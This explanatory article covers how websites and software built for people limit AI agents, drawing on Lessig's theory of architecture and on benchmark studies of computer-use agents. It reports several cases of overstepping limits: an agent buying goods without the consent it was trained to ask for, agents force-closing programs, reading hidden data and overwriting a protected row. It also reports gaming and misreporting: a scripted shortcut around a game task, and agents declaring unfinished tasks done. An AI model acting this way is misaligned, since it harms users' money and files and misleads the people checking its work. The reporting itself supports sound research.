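# How Environments Built for People Constrain AI Agents

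## Environments built for people and why they constrain software agents

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions in an environment to complete a task, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. Most agents work within websites, programs, accounts, payment systems and laws that people made for other people. These limit what an agent can do, often in ways that are easy to miss because human users meet the same conditions without noticing them. An agent buying a pair of shoes online would encounter most of these limits.

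The designer of an online shop's page expects the buyer to see the product photographs and to have a hand and a mouse for picking a size from a menu that opens under the pointer. The buyer takes a few minutes to choose, as people do. The shop can ration a scarce model at one pair per customer because each customer is one person. At the checkout she logs in and types her name. Her card works because a bank checked her identity before issuing it, and if the payment turns out to be fraudulent, the shop and the police have someone to look for.

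An agent using a website works from a screenshot or from the page's underlying text. It can click faster than any person, and a site that tests for this may slow it down or watch it more closely. One model can run as many separate copies at once, each with its own task and history. The only name an agent can enter is that of its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. Nobody can sue or fine the agent, because AI agents are not legal entities (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *Infrastructure for AI Agents*).

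The environment is everything outside the agent that it acts on or deals with, which in this example means the shop's site, the payment company, the bank, the seller's staff and the rules that bind them. Chan and colleagues define it in much the same way. They count the model as part of the agent, along with the parts that give it basic functions, such as memory and the scaffold (the software that gives the model access to tools and runs it in a loop), and they count tools and counterparties as part of the environment. An interface is what a user operates a program through, and the shop's windows, buttons and menus make up a graphical interface. An API is a set of commands that one program uses to call another without using the screen. A shop's server might use one to request money from the payment company, with the amount and the card number in fixed fields. A protocol is a shared set of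 rules that programs follow to exchange requests and answers, such as HTTPS, which keeps the card number private on its way from browser to shop.

### The claim

Some of an agent's apparent ability or restraint comes from the environment it acts in, so its behaviour can change when the environment changes, even if the model stays the same.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a critical review of research up to August 2026, describes any agent under study as a configured system S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the harness (or scaffold), E the environment and U the user or institution that delegates authority to it. A test score or an accident results from all four together. *When Agents Fail* (2026) has a similar scheme, in which a model and a harness form an executable agent and the environment is outside that agent. The claim in this section is about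 what happens when E changes and M stays fixed.

Researchers draw the border between the harness (H) and the environment (E) in different places. Zhu and Cai put tool descriptions and credential handling in the harness, while Chan and colleagues put the tools themselves in the environment. So when a model's results change after researchers give it a new set of commands, whether they changed the agent or its surroundings depends on which definition one uses. The change in results supports the weaker half of the claim, that performance depends on more than the model, more directly than the stronger half.

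Suppose the agent comes back without the shoes. It may lack the ability to buy them because it confuses European with American sizes, which it would do in any shop. Its developer may have trained it to ask before spending money, a habit it carries from site to site. It may have hit a deliberate guardrail, such as a bank's fifty-euro cap on its card. Or the size menu may open only when a mouse hovers over it, and the agent, working from the page's text, never finds it. Only the menu is the kind of constraint discussed here. Its designer wanted to save space on the page and did not have agents in mind.

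Some cases fit more than one of these categories. Site owners use CAPTCHAs, the puzzles with distorted letters or traffic lights, to keep software out, so they are guardrails. But they are meant to stop spammers and ticket touts, and they block an honest buyer's agent only as a side effect.

An agent's restraint is harder to interpret than its failure, because an agent that seems to hold back may only have been blocked. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes how Operator, OpenAI's browser-using agent, made a purchase when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. OpenAI had trained Operator to ask for consent before irreversible steps such as buying goods, but it didn't ask. If the checkout had required a password that only the user knew, Operator would have stopped and looked obedient despite the same lapse.

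A paper summary on the *All Science Papers* page of Apollo Research, a safety organisation, separates a system's capabilities (everything it could do) and propensities (its tendency to do it) from its "available affordances", the resources and openings that its environment offers for affecting the world. In these terms, the password is a matter of affordances, while the failure to ask is a matter of propensity.

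An agent's failure can't always be divided into a share caused by the model and a share caused by the environment. A hover menu stops a weak model but not a stronger one, so either a better model or a plainer page would fix the failure, and it makes little sense to ask what percentage of it each explains. *Position* (2026), which argues for testing AI systems as one would study behaviour, says that behaviour "isn't cleanly separable from its context". Researchers can still vary the context and observe what changes.

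### Perception, permission and visibility

The constraint takes three forms, and they need separate treatment because a change that loosens one may leave another alone or even tighten it.

*Perception and action* covers what the agent can detect and what it can operate. *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents* (2026) suggests that designers ask whether a page shows its important states, whether an agent can easily match an intended action to the right control, and whether the steps stay stable enough to rely on. An online shoe shop can do badly on all three and still please its human customers. For example, a faint change of colour may be the only sign that a size has sold out. Such a shop can suit people but not agents because, as *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) notes, designers of human interfaces aim for navigation and ease of use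 and tolerate ambiguous input, whereas an interface for agents needs structured input, explicit meaning and the same result every time.

*Permission* covers what the agent may do once it has found the button, and it depends much less on ability. Zhu and Cai observe that a model can reason well and have no authority to act, and that a weak model can hold broad credentials. In the shoe shop, a clumsy agent with the owner's saved card can buy forty pairs, while a brilliant agent without a card can't buy any. Whoever logs in as the customer can usually do whatever the customer can do. The shop has no login that allows browsing and filling the basket but not paying, because a person shopping for herself has no use for one.

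*Visibility* covers what the agent's owner, the shop, the bank and, afterwards, a court can see of the agent. Chan and colleagues note that a service that requires an account will, by default, attribute an agent's actions to the account holder. The shop's records then show that a customer bought shoes, but not that a program placed the order. The owner knows that an agent is at work but may not know what it is doing.

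Whether an API makes an agent's actions more visible depends on who is watching. Zhu and Cai call APIs the most legible action interface an agent can have, because each call names an operation and its arguments, and the service can check the caller and record the request. *Terminal Is All You Need* (2026) warns that a raw API may suit the agent but stay opaque to human oversight. Both can be right, because the shop's engineer can learn more from a log of typed calls than from a trail of mouse movements, but the owner at home can't see those calls unless someone builds a display. On the screen, the owner could have followed the pointer as it moved over pictures of shoes. Moving the agent from the screen to an API therefore makes perception and action easier, leaves permission roughly unchanged, and shifts visibility from the owner to the engineer.

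### Architecture as a regulator

The idea that surroundings govern behavior is much older than language-model agents. The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig (1999) applied it to the early internet in *The Law of the Horse* and in his book *Code*, published the same year. He argued that four things regulate what people do: law, social norms, markets and architecture, by which he meant the physical world as we find it. On the internet, the architecture is code, meaning the software and hardware that make the network what it is.

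*Code v2* (Lessig, 2006) uses smoking as its example. Law forbids selling cigarettes to minors, norms require a passenger to ask before smoking in someone's car, the market sets the price, and the cigarette's design (its smell, its nicotine) affects where and how easily one can smoke it. Law can also work through the other three. For example, a statute can change architecture by requiring builders to replace stairs with something a wheelchair can use.

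Lessig's appendix compares how law, norms, markets and architecture constrain people. Law and norms usually punish people after they act, whereas a price or a locked door constrains them at the moment they act. Laws need police and courts to enforce them, and norms need neighbours who notice violations, but a lock works by itself. Law and norms also constrain only people who know about them, while a lock stops a thief even if he doesn't know the door is locked.

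Lessig's four constraints (law, the market, norms and architecture) affect an agent buying shoes differently from a human shopper. Law has to act through the principal, the person the agent is shopping for, because there is no one else to punish. The principal also pays the market price. Norms affect the agent only to the extent that its developers have trained something like them into it. Only architecture constrains the agent directly and fully, whatever it has learned. Lessig devised this scheme for people, but extending it to agents suggests that the design of a checkout page may matter more for them than it ever did for human shoppers.

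Lessig's 1999 article also points out that a child in a street shop cannot easily hide being a child; age there is, in his phrase, "self-authenticating". On a website, all requests look alike. Being human was self-authenticating in the street shop too, so nobody listed it as a condition of sale. It has never been self-authenticating online, so site owners have had to infer it from speed, mouse movements and solved puzzles. Chan and colleagues cite several studies that found CAPTCHAs unreliable.

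*Regulation by Software* (2005), a reply to Lessig, argues that software is a distinct kind of regulator rather than a kind of architecture, because it works by rules, can be opaque, cannot be ignored, and is prone to sudden failure. For agents, this objection refines Lessig's view more than it refutes it. Walls wear down slowly, but a login check can disappear in a single update, along with whatever depended on it. Even a lock that stops most people will not stop everyone, and Lessig himself thought that structures influence behaviour without determining it.

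### Why the constraint stays hidden

Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, preferred the word "structure" to Lessig's "architecture", which suggests deliberate design. He divided structural constraints into explicit and latent ones. A fence is explicit because someone put it there to keep people out. Latent constraints are by-products of the state of technology. For a long time, people's anonymity depended mostly on the labour needed to gather scattered records about them. That labour protected their privacy as a legal rule would, though no legislature had imposed it. Surden argues that policymakers tend to overlook such constraints until a new technology reduces the labour and the protection disappears, often abruptly.

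Each order in the shoe shop takes a few minutes, which keeps any one buyer from placing ten thousand orders in a morning. This delay is a latent constraint that no one put there for that purpose. It is a form of friction, the time, effort or attention that an action requires in a given environment, and there is a legal theory of friction. An agent that can use the page quickly, or that gets an API, removes the delay without breaking any rule.

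Not every such obstacle is a safeguard. Surden adds that structural constraints impede harmless conduct as well as harmful conduct. The awkward menu that slows a reseller's thousand copies also slows a blind customer's agent trying to buy one pair. The protection these obstacles offer was already weakening. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that agents had difficulty with human interfaces but might soon overcome it. A year later, Zhu and Cai reported substantial gains in computer use, with some reliability problems remaining.

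Testing does not easily reveal these constraints. If a tester runs an agent in one mock shop, with a slow page and a dummy card, and it places a single sensible order, the result shows how the agent behaves in that shop but not whether its restraint comes from the model or the page. Zhu and Cai list live permissions and changing interfaces among the typical blind spots of published benchmarks, the standard task sets researchers use to compare agents. *Position* proposes taking realistic environments, altering details one at a time, and looking for what stays constant, for instance whether an agent is as cautious with risk when it invests as when it shops. Apollo Research concludes that auditors should examine any proposal to change the affordances of an AI system. On that view, connecting an old model to a new payment system would call for a new review even if the model itself had not changed.

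### Changing the agent or changing its surroundings

If an agent's behaviour depends on both the agent and its environment, people can intervene on either one. Chan and colleagues call work on the AI system itself, such as fine-tuning (further training) or prompting, a system-level intervention. They contrast this with *agent infrastructure*, which they define as technical systems and shared protocols, external to agents, that people design to mediate and influence how agents interact with their environments. This definition excludes memory stores and cloud computing, which an agent needs just to run.

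Their analogy is traffic, where driver training changes the driver, and traffic lights, roundabouts, emergency lanes and speed cameras change the road. A town needs both, because good drivers still need to know who goes first at a crossing, and lights do little to help a driver who cannot steer.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* describes three functions for agent infrastructure. It can attribute actions to particular agents or to the people behind them, for example through agent identifiers. It can shape interactions, for example by giving agents a separate channel into a shop, which the shop could close in an emergency while still serving human customers. It can also help to detect and repair harm, for example by reversing an order. In its summary of the paper, the Centre for the Governance of AI argues for building this infrastructure as well as aligning models. Alignment techniques make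 a model behave as intended, but they cannot assure the other party that a human will be held responsible when a user orders something illegal. Similarly, the shop would still not know whom to bill, however well a developer trained the shoe-buying agent.

The analogy leaves out constraints that nobody designed. Lights and roundabouts are there on purpose, as agent infrastructure is by definition, but much of what slows traffic in an old town is the narrowness of its streets. Lessig describes how the small, winding streets of Paris let revolutionaries barricade the city with few people, until Napoleon III had it rebuilt from 1853 with wide boulevards. Nobody had planned the old streets to favour insurgents, but the new ones took that advantage away. Similarly, a shop that replaces its human checkout with a channel for agents removes limits that nobody chose, though it can choose new ones.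 Whether people end up with more or less control over agents is disputed.

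## How agents operate screens designed for people

A computer-use agent operates software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person does. It can try to use any program that a person can use, without cooperation from the program's makers. But software designers assume that the user watches the screen continuously, remembers the previous page and knows, for example, roughly what an expense claim is. Agents have improved quickly at using software this way, and many of their remaining failures result from such assumptions.

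### The observe-act cycle

*Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (Lù, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that web agents run in. Suppose the instruction is to find all white shoes in size 10 and add them to a wishlist. The scaffold captures the state of the browser and passes it to the model with the instruction. The model picks an action, such as clicking the size filter. An automation program carries out the click, the page reloads with fewer shoes, and the scaffold captures the browser's new state. The loop repeats until the model signals that the task is done or runs out of steps.

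At step t, the model chooses an action a_t with probability π(a_t | i, o_t, h_t), where i is the instruction, o_t is the current observation and h_t is the record of earlier actions and observations. The action moves the website into a new state s_{t+1}, and the agent receives a new observation o_{t+1}, which shows only part of that state. If the shop sells its last white pair in size 10, the state changes at once, but the agent learns of the sale only if a later observation includes it.

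The agent sees nothing between observations. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with a scaffold that paused for three seconds after each action and allowed at most 500 steps per task. Some models could also batch their actions, such as clicking on a field, typing a name and moving to the next field in one step. Batching cut the average for Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, from about 190 steps per task to 103, but the agent takes the later actions in a batch without seeing the results of the earlier ones.

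### Screenshots, page code and accessibility trees

A screenshot is compact and works with any program that draws on a screen. But it leaves out anything not visible at that moment, such as the options in a closed menu or the products further down a page.

The alternative on the web is the page's code, which the browser holds as a tree of elements called the DOM (Document Object Model). The tree usually includes the closed menu and its contents, but not what the photographs depict. Most of it is useless to a shopper, because it also holds layout instructions and identifiers meant for the shop's server. Lù and colleagues point out that a change to the site can disrupt one form without disrupting the other. If a shop's programmers rewrite the site in a newer framework, the DOM can change completely while the page looks the same to customers. A visual redesign can change how the page looks while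 the DOM stays the same.

An accessibility tree is a structured list of a page's controls and labels, made for the screen readers that blind people use. An entry might read "button, Add to basket". The list is much shorter than the DOM, but its usefulness depends on the labels the site's developers wrote. If they built the size menu out of plain boxes without labels, the agent finds no sizes to choose from. The tree also omits colour and position, so an agent looking for white shoes relies on someone having written the word "white".

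Developers can combine these forms, and some draw numbered boxes on the screenshot to mark the controls. The strongest agents mostly use plain screenshots. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) copies the official results for a test described below. Its highest entry that reads the accessibility tree is a small model from 2025, which scored 47.3%, far below the leaders. This gap reflects what the builders of large models chose to train more than the merits of the tree.

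### What it costs to read a page

Model providers charge by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. Lù and colleagues estimated in June 2025 what it would cost to send page code to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A very large DOM can exceed a million tokens, the agent has to read it again at every step, and the price they assumed was $2 per million input tokens:

1 million tokens × 20 steps × $2 per million tokens = $40.

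That is $40 for one short errand, excluding the model's output. This is close to a worst case, since most pages are smaller.

Prices for the best models have risen since then. At the $8 per million input tokens listed on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, the $40 becomes $160, and at the $10 listed in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, it becomes $200. Caching can lower the bill a great deal. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for text that the model has recently processed, so one full reading and nineteen cached readings of an unchanged page would cost $11.80. A page that changes with every click loses part of that saving, so the cost of the waste that Lù and colleagues describe now depends on how much of the page changes between steps as well as on the page's size.

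### Scores on short and long tasks

XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong released *OSWorld*, the standard test of desktop agents, in April 2024. It has 369 tasks in ordinary programs, and a script checks the computer's final state after each one. People completed about 72% of the tasks, and the best model at the time completed 12%. The lab replaced this version in July 2025 with OSWorld-Verified, described in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025).

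The best single model on the new version that month, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 43.9%. By August 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% in the official results, close to the 85.0% in R&D World's (2026) table of laboratories' own figures. An agent that could also write code reached 90.2%. These scores are above the human figure, but the comparison is loose because the human testers worked on the 2024 version. The tasks are also short, and the median one takes a person about two minutes.

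*OSWorld 2.0* has 108 longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Most involve several programs or websites. In one, the agent has to claim travel expenses for a conference by reading the employer's rules, finding receipts in an inbox, checking them against a bank account and filling in a form.

These tasks have about 27 checkpoints each on average, such as a correct amount in a certain field, and are scored in two ways. The partial score is the weighted share of checkpoints that the agent passes, while strict completion counts a task only if the agent passes all of them. In the run that Yuan and colleagues describe, the agent worked on the expense claim for 493 steps and submitted it with an error in a daily allowance and a few images missing from the attachments. It earned a partial score of 0.76 and a strict score of zero. Both scores are useful to an employer,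 who could perhaps correct the form in a few minutes but couldn't pay the claim as submitted.

Strict scores fall quickly as the number of checkpoints grows. An agent with a 97% chance of passing each of 27 independent checkpoints would pass all of them only 44% of the time. Real checkpoints aren't independent, but the arithmetic helps explain why Claude Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% partial credit in June 2026 but finished only 20.6% of the tasks. The same model scored above 83% on OSWorld-Verified.

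Later models score much higher, but the test conditions differ from run to run. The table combines the June results with later ones from the two laboratories and from Steel.dev, a site that tracks reported scores and their settings.

| Model | Strict | Partial | Conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Original release, June 2026 | Yuan and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Run by Snorkel AI, a partner in the benchmark | Steel.dev |
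| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 32.0% | 66.9% | August release, Meta's own scaffold | Steel.dev |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | August release, tasks and grading modified by Anthropic | Steel.dev |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% | August release, offline tasks only | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 89.3% | OSWorld 2.1, offline tasks only | Anthropic |

The first two rows are the most comparable, and strict completion rises by about eleven points between them. The 89.3% is harder to compare. Anthropic's table lists GPT-6 Astra at 79.5% on OSWorld 2.1, seven points higher than OpenAI reported for the same model on the earlier version, so part of the rise to 89.3% probably comes from the new version or the set-up.

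An agent's score can also depend on how many steps it is allowed. On Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7's partial score rises from 20.3% with 150 steps to 49.1% with 500. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gets most of its credit early and gains only three points from the extra steps.

All of these agents worked in a controlled setting. Yuan and colleagues host their own imitations of Gmail, Slack, Booking.com and other services, partly to avoid the changing layouts and bot blocking that an agent would face on real sites.

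### Screens that change while the agent is thinking

Yuan and colleagues read the records of the runs to see why agents failed, and concluded that the models available in June 2026 rarely lacked the basic ability to click or write code. Newer models have higher averages, but an average doesn't show which failures no longer occur.

Some failures occur because designers assume the user is watching the screen. In a hotel-booking task, a special offer drifts across the search results, and the agent has to close it before choosing the hotel. A person can do this easily, but the agent takes a screenshot, locates the close button and clicks there after the offer has moved. Of the tasks that a skilled person could finish in under half an hour, only 11% were easy for the agents and 44% were hard. Yuan and colleagues attribute much of that gap to moving screens and to media that the agent has to check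 visually.

Yuan and colleagues call the moving pop-up a structural limit that no amount of extra reasoning can overcome, but their own results weaken this claim somewhat. Claude Opus 4.7 got past the offer and went on to the checkout, and GPT-5.5 finished three of the six tasks with moving screens. It passed one of these, Chrome's dinosaur game, by inserting a script into the page that read the pixels and sent the key presses. Yuan and colleagues said that run did not test the intended skill. The limit seems real for an agent that can only look and click, but an agent that can write code may get around it.

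Other changes are slow enough to see but easy to miss. Office programs show new messages in the corner of the screen because people notice them there while doing something else. In a purchase-order task, the agent reads a manager's rules in a chat channel and starts on the form. While it works, the manager posts an exception for one camera, then raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. Agents often failed to revise a plan they had already settled on. Yet GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each finished three of the ten tasks in which information arrived midway, roughly twice their overall rate. With only ten tasks, these results show little more than that agents can sometimes succeed when a message arrives late.

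### Information that is not on the screen

The expense form requires an employee number and a cost centre. Its designer could expect the person filing it to know both, but the agent had to find them in an old expense report, which it opened at step 139. It later lost track of details it had already seen. A person can remember such details or write them down, but an agent may keep them only in a compressed summary of its earlier reasoning, and it loses some of them over hundreds of steps.

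Yuan and colleagues think current agents are weakest when they must recover, update or reconcile information that the instruction doesn't supply. The raw scores don't show this. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 50.4% partial credit on tasks with unstated information, slightly above its overall average, compared with 43.9% on tasks that need visual precision. But most tasks involve several difficulties at once, so raw scores can't isolate the effect of any one. The claim is based instead on the researchers' judgement of where each run went wrong, which is reasonable evidence but weaker than a controlled comparison.

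*StateAct*, a 2026 method that gives an agent the program's internal state before the pixels, raised a fairly small model's score from 7.6 to 43.2 on OSWorld 2.0 and from 66.9 to 81.1 on OSWorld-Verified. The larger gain on OSWorld 2.0, which has longer tasks, gives some support to the idea that hidden information is a major obstacle in those tasks, although the model also had more room to improve on them.

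### Precise pointing

Designers assume that users who can see a small button can click it. In 2024, this was one of the main things models could not do. XLANG Lab found that they struggled to match an intended action to the right spot on the screen. They also didn't know how to use many of the programs.

Better models have mostly solved this problem for controls that stay still. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding controls in screenshots of professional software, up from 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the June tests, agents still had difficulty dragging and aligning objects. GPT-5.5 repeatedly tried to drag the pieces of an interactive puzzle into place but didn't complete it. Yuan and colleagues recorded some trouble reading or using visible controls in 46% of Claude Opus 4.7's runs, so a basic ability to click doesn't mean that an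 agent clicks reliably. The figure for GPT-5.5 was 20%, but it worked mostly through code and files, so it had fewer chances to make these errors.

### Knowledge that people bring with them

Professional software is designed for people trained to use it. In one task, the agent receives an engineering drawing of a support bracket and has to build the part in FreeCAD, a mechanical design program, without being told which operations to use. After 202 steps, the agent had built a part that looked like the bracket, but the main cylinder had the wrong diameter, and it received a partial score of 0.35. Agents may have improved since then. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 95.9% on BenchCAD, a separate test of computer-aided design.

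Some of the knowledge agents lack is about how the result will be used. GPT-5.5 correctly identified the effects in a video tutorial on animated slides. It then delivered a series of rendered images, which look similar but can't be edited as slides. Agents also sample video as still frames, so they may detect which objects appear but miss how long a transition lasts.

People also know when to stop and ask. In one visa application task, the bank certificate shows $12,000, but the programme requires $18,000. Weaker models submitted the application anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 noticed the shortfall, asked the user for a new certificate and checked it before continuing. The stronger models can therefore recognise when to stop and ask, though only six of the 108 tasks test this.

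### Time, checking and cost

A form with a "Submit" button is designed for someone who reads it over before clicking. In the June tests, agents spent less than 7% of their effort detecting and repairing their own mistakes. In about four fifths of the runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the agent stopped or declared the task done while important work or doubts remained. Longer tasks leave more to check, and GPT-5.5 finished fewer of them. It completed 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, 5% of those that take between 137 and 163 minutes, and, like every other model in that comparison, none of the longer ones.

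Agents have become faster. In simulations by OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra needed about 40 minutes per task on the offline part of the benchmark, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it earned more credit. An agent that takes longer than a person to close a pop-up can still finish an afternoon's paperwork sooner. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task, or about $350 per finished task, since it finished roughly one in five.

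### Agents that leave the screen

Many agents go outside the interface. Yuan and colleagues examined 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found that the agent bypassed the visible interface in about a third of them, for instance by changing system settings, calling hidden commands or forcing a program to close. In one run, an agent that encountered an unexpected prompt repeatedly shut down LibreOffice and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. In about 14% of the runs, the agent read internal data that the application doesn't show users.

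Such shortcuts can save many steps, but they can also do damage that the screen would have prevented. In the purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7 worked more through the screen and left that row intact, but it missed a late approval. The models differed as well as their methods, so this example doesn't show how much of the difference in results came from the interface.

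## What happens when only the interface changes

The two agents in the purchase-order task ran on different models, so their results can't show how much the choice of interface mattered. In a matched comparison, researchers give one model the same tasks and starting files twice, change only the interface (part of E in Zhu and Cai's notation), and grade both sets of results with the same checking program. Apart from chance, any difference in the success rate comes from the interface.

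The checking program has to work for both interfaces. If it inspects the saved file, it can grade a slide deck the same way whether the agent made it by clicking or by writing code. Researchers have to exclude tasks whose results aren't saved in the file, such as setting the zoom to 150%.

In an early example from programming, John Yang, Carlos Jimenez and colleagues built SWE-agent in 2024. It gave a language model its own commands for searching, viewing and editing code, in place of the command line that human programmers use. With these commands, the same model fixed more bugs. But the researchers wrote the commands themselves, based on what they had already decided a model needs.

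### Four releases of the same program

*A Decade in a Day* (Wu, Tao and Guo, 2026) tested agents on several releases of desktop programs, whose interfaces nobody had designed for agents. Software makers revise a program's interface for years while its main functions stay much the same, so different releases offer similar functions through different interfaces. The study used four releases of each of six programs: Writer (word processing), Impress (presentations), Inkscape (drawing), Blender (3D), FreeCAD (engineering) and QGIS (mapping). Two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, attempted 255 tasks, each on all four releases of the relevant program.

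The agents wrote code that called each release's API instead of using the screen, so the experiment compares older and newer interfaces for human programmers. An agent had three attempts at each task and passed if at least one produced a correct file. Before accepting a task, Wu and colleagues checked that every release had some way to produce the required file, so that agents would not fail on an old release merely because it lacked a feature.

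The newest release beat the oldest in all 12 series (two models on six programs). If the release made no difference and each series were an independent coin toss, this would happen once in 4,096 trials. The series aren't independent, since both models did the same tasks, but chance is still an unlikely explanation. The gains were larger on QGIS, where Haiku rose from 33% to 65% and DeepSeek from 41% to 69%, than on Impress, where Haiku rose from 33% to 52% and DeepSeek from 40% to 58%.

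However, a new release fixes bugs as well as changing the interface, and a model may have seen more code for one release than for another during training. Screening the tasks addresses the worst bugs but not the difference in training data.

Individual runs show the interface's effect more directly. In one QGIS task, the agent had to colour a map of countries by GDP, using bands of equal width. In release 3.10, it had to work out eleven bands itself and build the colouring through a long chain of poorly documented calls. It failed after 33 turns (exchanges between the model and the software) and 662,000 input tokens. Release 3.44 has clearer descriptions and a single operation that creates all the bands from their width. With this release, the same agent succeeded in 11 turns and 36,000 tokens.

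### Discoverability, granularity and observability

From such runs, Wu and colleagues derived three properties of an interface that suits agents.

*Discoverability* means an agent can find out, while the program is running, which operations exist, what they do and what arguments they take. In FreeCAD 0.21, a designer who wanted to reuse a dimension had to store it in a named spreadsheet cell, where an agent is unlikely to look. FreeCAD 1.0 can store such values in a dedicated object that appears in the list of the model's parts.

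*Granularity* is how closely the operations match what users want done. An interface with poor granularity requires many small calls for one ordinary goal, and each call is another chance to make a mistake. Between the oldest and newest releases tested, the QGIS toolbox grew from 272 operations to 440. Inkscape gained a way to handle a multi-page document as a unit, which cut one export task from 101 turns to 30.

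*Observability* means that an agent can read a result back at the same level as it made the change. QGIS has a command that sets the angle of a fill pattern but no matching command to read it. To check its work, the agent has to inspect the layers that make up the pattern.

The first two properties explain the examples well, but the evidence for them is uneven, and they don't predict every series. Wu and colleagues counted turns and operations on the tasks that a model had solved in all four releases. On QGIS, Haiku needed 30% fewer operations with the newest release than with the oldest, but it spent just as many turns exploring. DeepSeek spent 31% fewer turns exploring but needed slightly more operations. Both models gained about 30 points, so granularity may have helped Haiku and discoverability may have helped DeepSeek. On Writer, DeepSeek explored 28% more with the newest release and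 still succeeded more often.

Observability hardly improved from one release to the next, so the researchers tested it another way. They found 581 runs in which the agent reported success but had saved a wrong file. In 416 of these, the agent had read back part of its result and still missed the error. Being able to check the result is therefore not enough, though a later experiment showed that it helps.

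### A command set generated for agents

Wu and colleagues then built ANIS, a system that generates a new set of commands for a program already installed on a computer. ANIS queries the running program for its operations, tries them out, saves and reopens the file, and keeps those whose effects persist. It groups the commands by the objects they act on, such as map layers, and adds a command for reading each value where the program allows it. When a sequence of commands recurs in at least three requests and serves a common goal, ANIS can bundle it into a single command. One such command creates a printable map with its legend, scale bar and title. Generating the commands takes between 17 and 36 hours per program.

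The test of ANIS covered 368 tasks in eight programs, two of which weren't used to develop the method. ANIS raised DeepSeek's success rate from 68.5% with the programs' own APIs to 74.5%, and Haiku's from 61.4% to 67.4%. Both models used about three quarters fewer tokens per task. The bundled commands contributed a little over two points of the gain, but ANIS had learned them from tasks in the same set. On 110 tasks that it hadn't learned from, the commands raised successes from 64 to 67.

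In FreeCAD, DeepSeek fell from 96.8% to 77.4% with the new commands. Many FreeCAD operations work only if the right sketch or part already exists, and ANIS discarded some of these operations because they failed when it tried them. A cleaner interface can therefore give an agent fewer operations than the one it replaced.

In the experiment on observability, the researchers told DeepSeek not to use any commands that read a file's state. Its success rate fell from 72.3% to 60.3%. The rate fell by 30 points in the spreadsheet program Calc and 20 in Writer, but did not change in three other programs. In one Blender task, the agent had to turn a chair to face a table. It rotated the chair by 180 degrees without reading its starting position and received a message that the command had succeeded, but the chair still faced the wrong way.

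A stronger model can make up for a poor interface. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77.4% with the programs' own APIs, higher than either of the other models scored with ANIS. Providing the official manuals did not help the way better commands did. Of four models given the manuals, one gained 1.4 points and the other three lost between one and two points.

### Screens compared with commands

These experiments compare one set of commands with another. Researchers who compared commands with the screen have reached conflicting results.

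*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) compared screen agents with command-line agents on 440 desktop tasks in 18 programs. The screen agents could only look, click and type, and the command-line agents had to make changes through CLI-Anything, which generates command sets for existing programs. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma et al., 2026) ran a similar comparison on 343 tasks but also let the command-line agent write its own scripts.

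In *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on Android phones, where the command-line agents used a debugging tool made for developers. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) built software for tasks such as navigating a 3D scene, and gave it both a screen and an API.

| Comparison | Screen | Commands or API | Same model? |
|---|---|---|---|
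| Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% | Yes |
| Zhou and colleagues, best agent of each kind | 59.1% | 48.2% | No |
| Zhou and colleagues, after repairs to the commands | 59.1% | 69.3% | No |
| Wei and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.0% | 67.2% | Yes |
| Gu and colleagues, standard phone tasks | 69.3% | 71.8% | No |
| Gu and colleagues, tasks chosen to suit commands | 33.3% | 68.9% | No |
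| Aggarwal and Welleck, navigation by dialogue | 63.4% | 67.4% | Yes |

The screen is ahead by about 35 points in the first row and behind by slightly more in the sixth. Most of this variation comes from what the commands covered, which tasks the researchers chose, and what else changed along with the interface.

### Missing commands

Zhou and colleagues lead with a comparison between two different models, in which GPT-5.4 scored 59.1% and the newer GPT-5.5 scored 48.2%. The gap is much wider when GPT-5.4 is used for both interfaces. Claude Opus 4.7 shows a similar gap, scoring 55.9% by screen and 24.3% by command.

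A program's screen gives access to nearly everything the program can do, but a command set covers only the functions someone has written commands for. The researchers estimated that the original commands could reliably meet only 37.6% of the conditions that the checking programs tested. They also read 80 failed command-line runs and attributed 93.8% of the failures to missing or faulty commands.

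They then had GPT-5.5 repair the commands, guided by the checking programs' code, and its success rate rose to 69.3%. This figure is an upper bound, because the repairs were aimed at the test itself. Even with the repaired commands, GPT-5.5 still completed only 35.3% of the web tasks, whereas GPT-5.4 completed 88.2% of them by screen.

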